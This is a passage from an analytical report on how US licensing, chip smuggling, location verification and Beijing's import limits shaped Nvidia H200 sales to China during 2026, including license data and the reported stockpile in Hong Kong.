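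2026 was not a proper test of this, because so few licensed chips reached China. CNA's sources said that small numbers of H200s were also arriving through intermediaries and indirect routes, so licensing had not ended unofficial trade even in the H200. But that trade may only reflect a black market created by Beijing's limits.

The year 2024 is a better test because Chinese companies could then buy Nvidia's H20 without a US license. Smugglers still moved an estimated 140,000 chips more powerful than the H20 that year. They might have moved more if the H20 had not been available, but a legal supply of weaker chips clearly did not end the demand for better ones. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* similarly argues that if the H200 is sold legally, smugglers may simply switch to Blackwell and Rubin.

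Legal sales probably replace some smuggling of the same chip, but not much smuggling of better ones. Legal sales also make smuggled H200s harder to spot. Before 2026, almost any H200 in Shenzhen was evidence of a violation. Now an investigator who finds one has to show that it did not come from a licensed shipment, which is difficult without a record of serial numbers.

Tang and Tran warn that restricting cloud access may move demand toward smuggling and the gray market. The November 2026 rule is too recent for anyone to measure any such shift, and B300 prices were already very high before it took effect.

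### Location checks built into chips

Some have proposed complementing licensing with chips that report their location. In a common design, a computer at a known location sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

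According to Tang and Tran, early versions of location verification can locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai, but it can leave the country unclear near a border. They see it as a way to decide which chips to investigate first, such as those that stop responding or respond from the wrong country. BIS has so few inspectors that such a list would help it a lot.

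Location checks would help most against the smuggling of chips first sold to another country. They would do little about a licensed H200 that a Shanghai cloud company gave to a military institute across town, because the chip would still be in the right city. A chip in Malaysia that a company in Beijing rents would also pass a location check.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require location verification on exported advanced chips and make exporters tell BIS when they learn of a diversion. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export control bills in April 2026, but the Chip Security Act does not appear to have become law as of early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it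 again.

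## Licenses, shipments and Beijing's import limits in 2026

A licensed H200 could reach a buyer in mainland China only if BIS allowed the export and Chinese officials allowed the import. For most of 2026, BIS was willing to approve far more chips than Beijing was.

### From the first orders to the first license

At the end of December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, about three times as many as Nvidia had in stock. Nvidia had told them it hoped to start delivering before the Lunar New Year in mid-February, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Nvidia planned to start with 40,000 to 80,000 chips, all from existing stock.

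Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* relays a report that China's National Development and Reform Commission and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they wanted and how they would use them. Two people at the meetings said the officials were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips.

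In mid-January, as BIS was publishing its rule, Chinese customs officials reportedly told customs agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Beijing then seemed to relent. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) cites a Reuters report that China had agreed in January to import several hundred thousand of the chips, with the first going to three unnamed internet companies. Cybernews reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had received approval to buy at least 400,000 H200s, which may be the same chips, but it does not make clear which government gave the approval.

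None of these chips reached China that winter. BIS issued Nvidia's first license in February, for a small amount. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors late that month that the company had earned nothing from it and did not know whether China would allow any imports, according to China Daily (2026).

### Licenses without deliveries

By mid-May, BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips to them. A source in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) said the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. The source said changes on the US side had partly prompted the guidance, but did not say what had changed. The license terms are one possibility, since Alibaba and ByteDance had proposed edits to them earlier in the year.

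Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, joined President Trump's trip to Beijing that week, hoping to get the sales moving. A week later, MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reported that Beijing had still not formally approved H200 imports. Whatever Chinese officials had agreed to in January was not enough to get the chips through customs.

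BIS approved 879,868 chips for sale between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House committee's data. Mathur lists some of the largest approvals, which allowed Nvidia to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and 24,780 to DiDi, and AMD to sell 225,000 under its three approvals. That leaves at most about 655,000 of the total for Nvidia. All the orders Mathur lists had the status "not shipped" in the data, which fits Reuters' reporting in May.

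Deliveries had begun by July 14, when Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler was referring to "H200s and equivalents", which would include AMD's MI325X, and to Hong Kong as well as the mainland. BIS was still adding buyers, and *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese firms had just received approval for Nvidia and AMD chips.

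### How Beijing limited imports

Beijing does not appear to have published any rule on H200 imports, so outsiders know its policy through people who spoke to reporters. According to The Information, cited in a Reuters report on AsiaOne, Chinese officials told companies in July that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s for training AI models. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips. For inference, running finished models, officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

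In August, James reported that China was issuing import licenses case by case and that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That requirement appears to conflict with the American rules, which do not offer case-by-case review for Chinese data centers abroad. A company with 75,000 licensed chips and permission to import 10,000 could not simply install the other 65,000 in Singapore.

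Hong Kong and Macau are the only places that could satisfy both governments. Both are separate customs territories, so chips there have not entered the mainland. But BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so the United States counts a chip sent there as exported to China. This may partly explain why so many H200s reportedly ended up in Hong Kong.

### Why Beijing refused chips its companies wanted

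In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any, and Beijing then told companies not to use the chip. Some analysts saw the complaint as a negotiating tactic to get a better chip such as the H200, according to *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

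Beijing also resisted the H200. It had a new security objection because Washington routed the chips through the United States, where Chinese officials feared someone could tamper with them.

It is unclear how sincere the security complaint was. Officials who expected sabotage would have had good reason to keep the chips away from the country's leading AI developers, yet Beijing let the largest internet companies train models on them. But a worried official might also allow training and discourage inference, because a chip that runs a chatbot handles users' private messages, while a training cluster can be cut off from the internet.

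Beijing probably limited imports mainly because it worried about depending on American technology. Reuters' sources gave this reason for the delays in November, and it explains the split between training and inference better than security does. Chinese chips are weakest at training large models, so refusing all H200s would have hurt Chinese developers badly. Huawei's chips can run finished models, so Beijing could keep that demand for domestic suppliers. Beijing also had some reason for caution, since the US government stopped H20 sales for three months in 2025 and Nvidia itself ended H200 shipments in 2026 without notice.

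Reuters reported in October, according to AsiaOne, that three Chinese internet companies had placed large orders for a Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance together ordered over 3 million of these cards. Their combined sticker price is over $35 billion, compared with $24 billion for 890,000 H200s. The cards are weak enough to comply with the export controls, so neither the laboratory test nor the 50 percent ceiling applies to them. If Beijing lets them in, its objection to American chips is narrower than it looks, or applies mainly to the ones that compete with Huawei's best. But the report covers only orders, and Chinese officials may block these cards too.

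### The first sales

By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, and other Chinese companies expected similar amounts soon, according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. ByteDance's and Tencent's shipments were each about 13 percent of what BIS would allow under the lower reported limit of 75,000 chips per company.

The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) dates the first shipments to the quarter that ended on July 26, when they made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue. Nvidia (2026) forecast $108 billion in total revenue for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data center computing chips to China. In that quarter, which ended on October 25, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there, or 2.2 percent of its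 data center revenue by Eastland and Ford's calculation.

Nvidia has not said how many chips this was, so any estimate depends on the assumed price. The table uses the $27,000 that Chinese customers were reportedly paying, along with the lowest and highest prices the Institute for Progress found in the United States. The third column adds 1 percent of the July quarter's data center revenue, $0.89 billion, which is more than Nvidia sold to China in that quarter. The last column compares the result with 850,000, CNAS's estimate of the ceiling for H200s alone.

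| Average price | Chips in the October quarter | Chips in both quarters, at most | Share of the H200 ceiling, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17,000 | 141,000 | 194,000 | 23% |
| $27,000 | 89,000 | 122,000 | 14% |
| $34,000 | 71,000 | 97,000 | 11% |

These are upper limits on the number of H200s at each price, because some of the revenue may have come from other Hopper products. Even the largest figure is below the 200,000 that Chinese officials were reportedly prepared to approve. The figures are also consistent with what buyers told Reuters. At $27,000 a chip, the October quarter's sales would have given nine companies about 10,000 each, and Reuters' source said that "several" had received that many.

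Nvidia had hoped to start by delivering up to 80,000 chips around February, but it took until October to sell about that many. Its licensed sales in China through October came to less than 7 percent of the $50 billion that Huang had estimated the country's AI market would be worth in 2026.

### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

On November 6, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. The report, as carried by AsiaOne, attributed the figure to two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia and the Hong Kong government did not respond to requests for comment.

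At $27,000 each, these chips would be worth $16.2 billion, about five times the most Nvidia could have earned from licensed sales to China. If Nvidia had already sold them all, the average price would have been below $5,500, less than the roughly $6,750 that an H200 probably costs it to supply. So if the chips exist, Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales.

Nvidia could have shipped H200s to a Hong Kong warehouse without recording revenue from them. A company normally records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, and a Chinese buyer without an import permit might refuse to take control of the chips there. Nvidia also had plenty of stock, reportedly holding about 700,000 H200s in late 2025 and making another 250,000 in early 2026.

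The rest of the story is harder to believe. Kessler said in July that very few H200s had gone to the mainland or Hong Kong, so nearly all of the 600,000 would have had to arrive in the next 16 weeks. Each would have needed a US license. Adding the 89,000 or so that Nvidia probably sold in the October quarter gives about 689,000, more than the 655,000 at most that BIS could have licensed for Nvidia by May. BIS approved more buyers after that, so this isn't impossible. But Nvidia would also have owed about $4 billion in tariffs on chips it had not sold, while telling investors to expect nothing from China.

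The sources may have mixed up chips in storage with chips on order or under license. Some of the stock might also belong to intermediaries who got H200s without a US license, in which case it would not be evidence about Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's revenue figure is more reliable than the stockpile claim, because the company reports it to investors and can face lawsuits if it is wrong. The stockpile claim comes from two anonymous people, and no published record confirms it.

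### How close exports came to the ceiling

The stockpile matters for the 50 percent ceiling because BIS counts exports to Hong Kong as exports to China, whether or not Beijing lets the chips go any further. At $27,000 a chip, Nvidia had used about 10 to 14 percent of CNAS's H200 ceiling, excluding the stockpile. Including it would raise that share to 81 to 85 percent, leaving room for only another 130,000 to 160,000 chips.

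Licensed volumes came closer to the ceiling than deliveries did. If BIS counts a chip when it grants the license, Nvidia may have used as much as 77 percent of its ceiling by May. Adding AMD's chips brings total approvals to about 880,000, just under CNAS's combined ceiling of 890,000, but the match may be partly a coincidence because each product has its own ceiling.

AMD's approvals are more likely to have broken the rule, if they were for the MI325X and not the weaker MI308. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the approvals included the MI325X. Nobody appears to have reported any MI325X deliveries to China, so a breach would have had no known practical effect.

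### Nvidia's halt

On November 17, Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. In a later statement about the House data, Nvidia added only that it had stopped "despite receiving some licenses".

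Beijing's refusals are one plausible reason Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that China had largely refused to accept the chips even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Nvidia's licensed sales had grown at least 2.7 times from one quarter to the next, and a company with growing sales would not normally stop just because its chips were getting through Chinese customs slowly.

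Politics in Washington probably mattered more. Huang, the loudest advocate for selling to China, had left Nvidia a week earlier in a scandal that led to questions in Congress about chip smuggling. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the next chief executive would have to "navigate those waters very carefully", according to The Straits Times. Nvidia gave up little by stopping the sales, which were only about 2 percent of its data center revenue and on which it had to pay the 25 percent tariff.

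The November 2026 rule on remote access came out the day before, but it did not change the terms for selling H200s to China, so it can't have forced Nvidia to stop. Nvidia may have taken it as a sign that more restrictions would follow.

The halt's effect on any chips already in Hong Kong is unclear. If Nvidia still owns them, they will presumably stay there or go to customers elsewhere. If Chinese companies or distributors own them, the owners could still bring them into the mainland whenever Beijing agrees.

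Chinese officials had warned the United States against further chip export restrictions the week before, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. After the new rule, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. Beijing made these objections while its own import limits were keeping out chips that Washington had already licensed.

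### Scrutiny of the approvals

In December 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks asked the Commerce Department to disclose each H200 license within 48 hours of approving it. The public got its first detailed figures on November 19, 2026, when Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used powers under the Export Control Reform Act to release the licensing data.

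Much of the criticism concerned four buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes help China's military. BIS had approved 272,000 chips for them, or 31 percent of the total. McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious national security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

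The dates weaken the criticism for three of the four companies. Eastland and Ford explain that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list in February, withdrew that list, and included them again in June, after the approvals. The criticism is stronger for Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025 and got the most chips, 150,000. The list does not ban exports, but the January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that the chips are not for military use. BIS has not published how it checked this for Tencent.

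On the same day, Stanciuc relayed the allegation that Kessler had pressed staff to license H200s faster, sometimes over other agencies' objections. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter. An Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg that review and licensing had taken more than half a year. Both accounts could be true, since officials often rush a decision after a long delay.

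According to Outlook India, the Commerce Department replied that its H200 licensing rests on the January 2026 rule, which adds significant national security requirements. That answers the question of legal authority, which few critics had raised, but does not address whether Kessler overruled the staff. BIS did not respond to Bloomberg.

Congress planned to ask more questions in December. Huang was due to brief three House committees behind closed doors on December 1, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had agreed to brief the Senate Banking Committee. Mast's committee also asked Kessler to testify in early December, but as of November 20 he had not publicly agreed.

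### What limited deliveries at each stage

| Period | US licenses for Nvidia chips | Sold to Chinese buyers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to mid-February | none | none | BIS licensing and Chinese customs |
| Late February to June | up to 655,000 by May | few or none | Beijing |
| July to October | more buyers, amounts unpublished | about 71,000 to 194,000 | Beijing's allocations |
| From November 17 | Nvidia stopped using them | none announced | Nvidia's own decision |

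US licensing limited shipments only at the start. Even then, an earlier license might have made little difference, because Chinese customs officials had reportedly blocked the chip in mid-January. From late February, Nvidia held a license it could not use, and by May it held licenses for several times as many chips as Beijing would let in.

Testing is the hardest limit to rule out, because nobody has published when the laboratories received the chips or how long testing took. The delay from February to July is long enough to include setting up a testing program. But Kress told investors in both February and May that the uncertainty was over Chinese import permission, and Nvidia had a strong reason to mention any testing problem. Once Beijing began to approve purchases, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips in a quarter, so testing was evidently not much of a bottleneck by then.

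The 50 percent ceiling did not hold back any deliveries, though it may have influenced how many licenses BIS granted. It would have mattered much more if Beijing had opened its market. Companies asked for 3.4 million chips and BIS approved about a quarter of them, so Chinese buyers would have reached the American limits within months. Because Beijing opened the market only slightly, those limits were barely tested.
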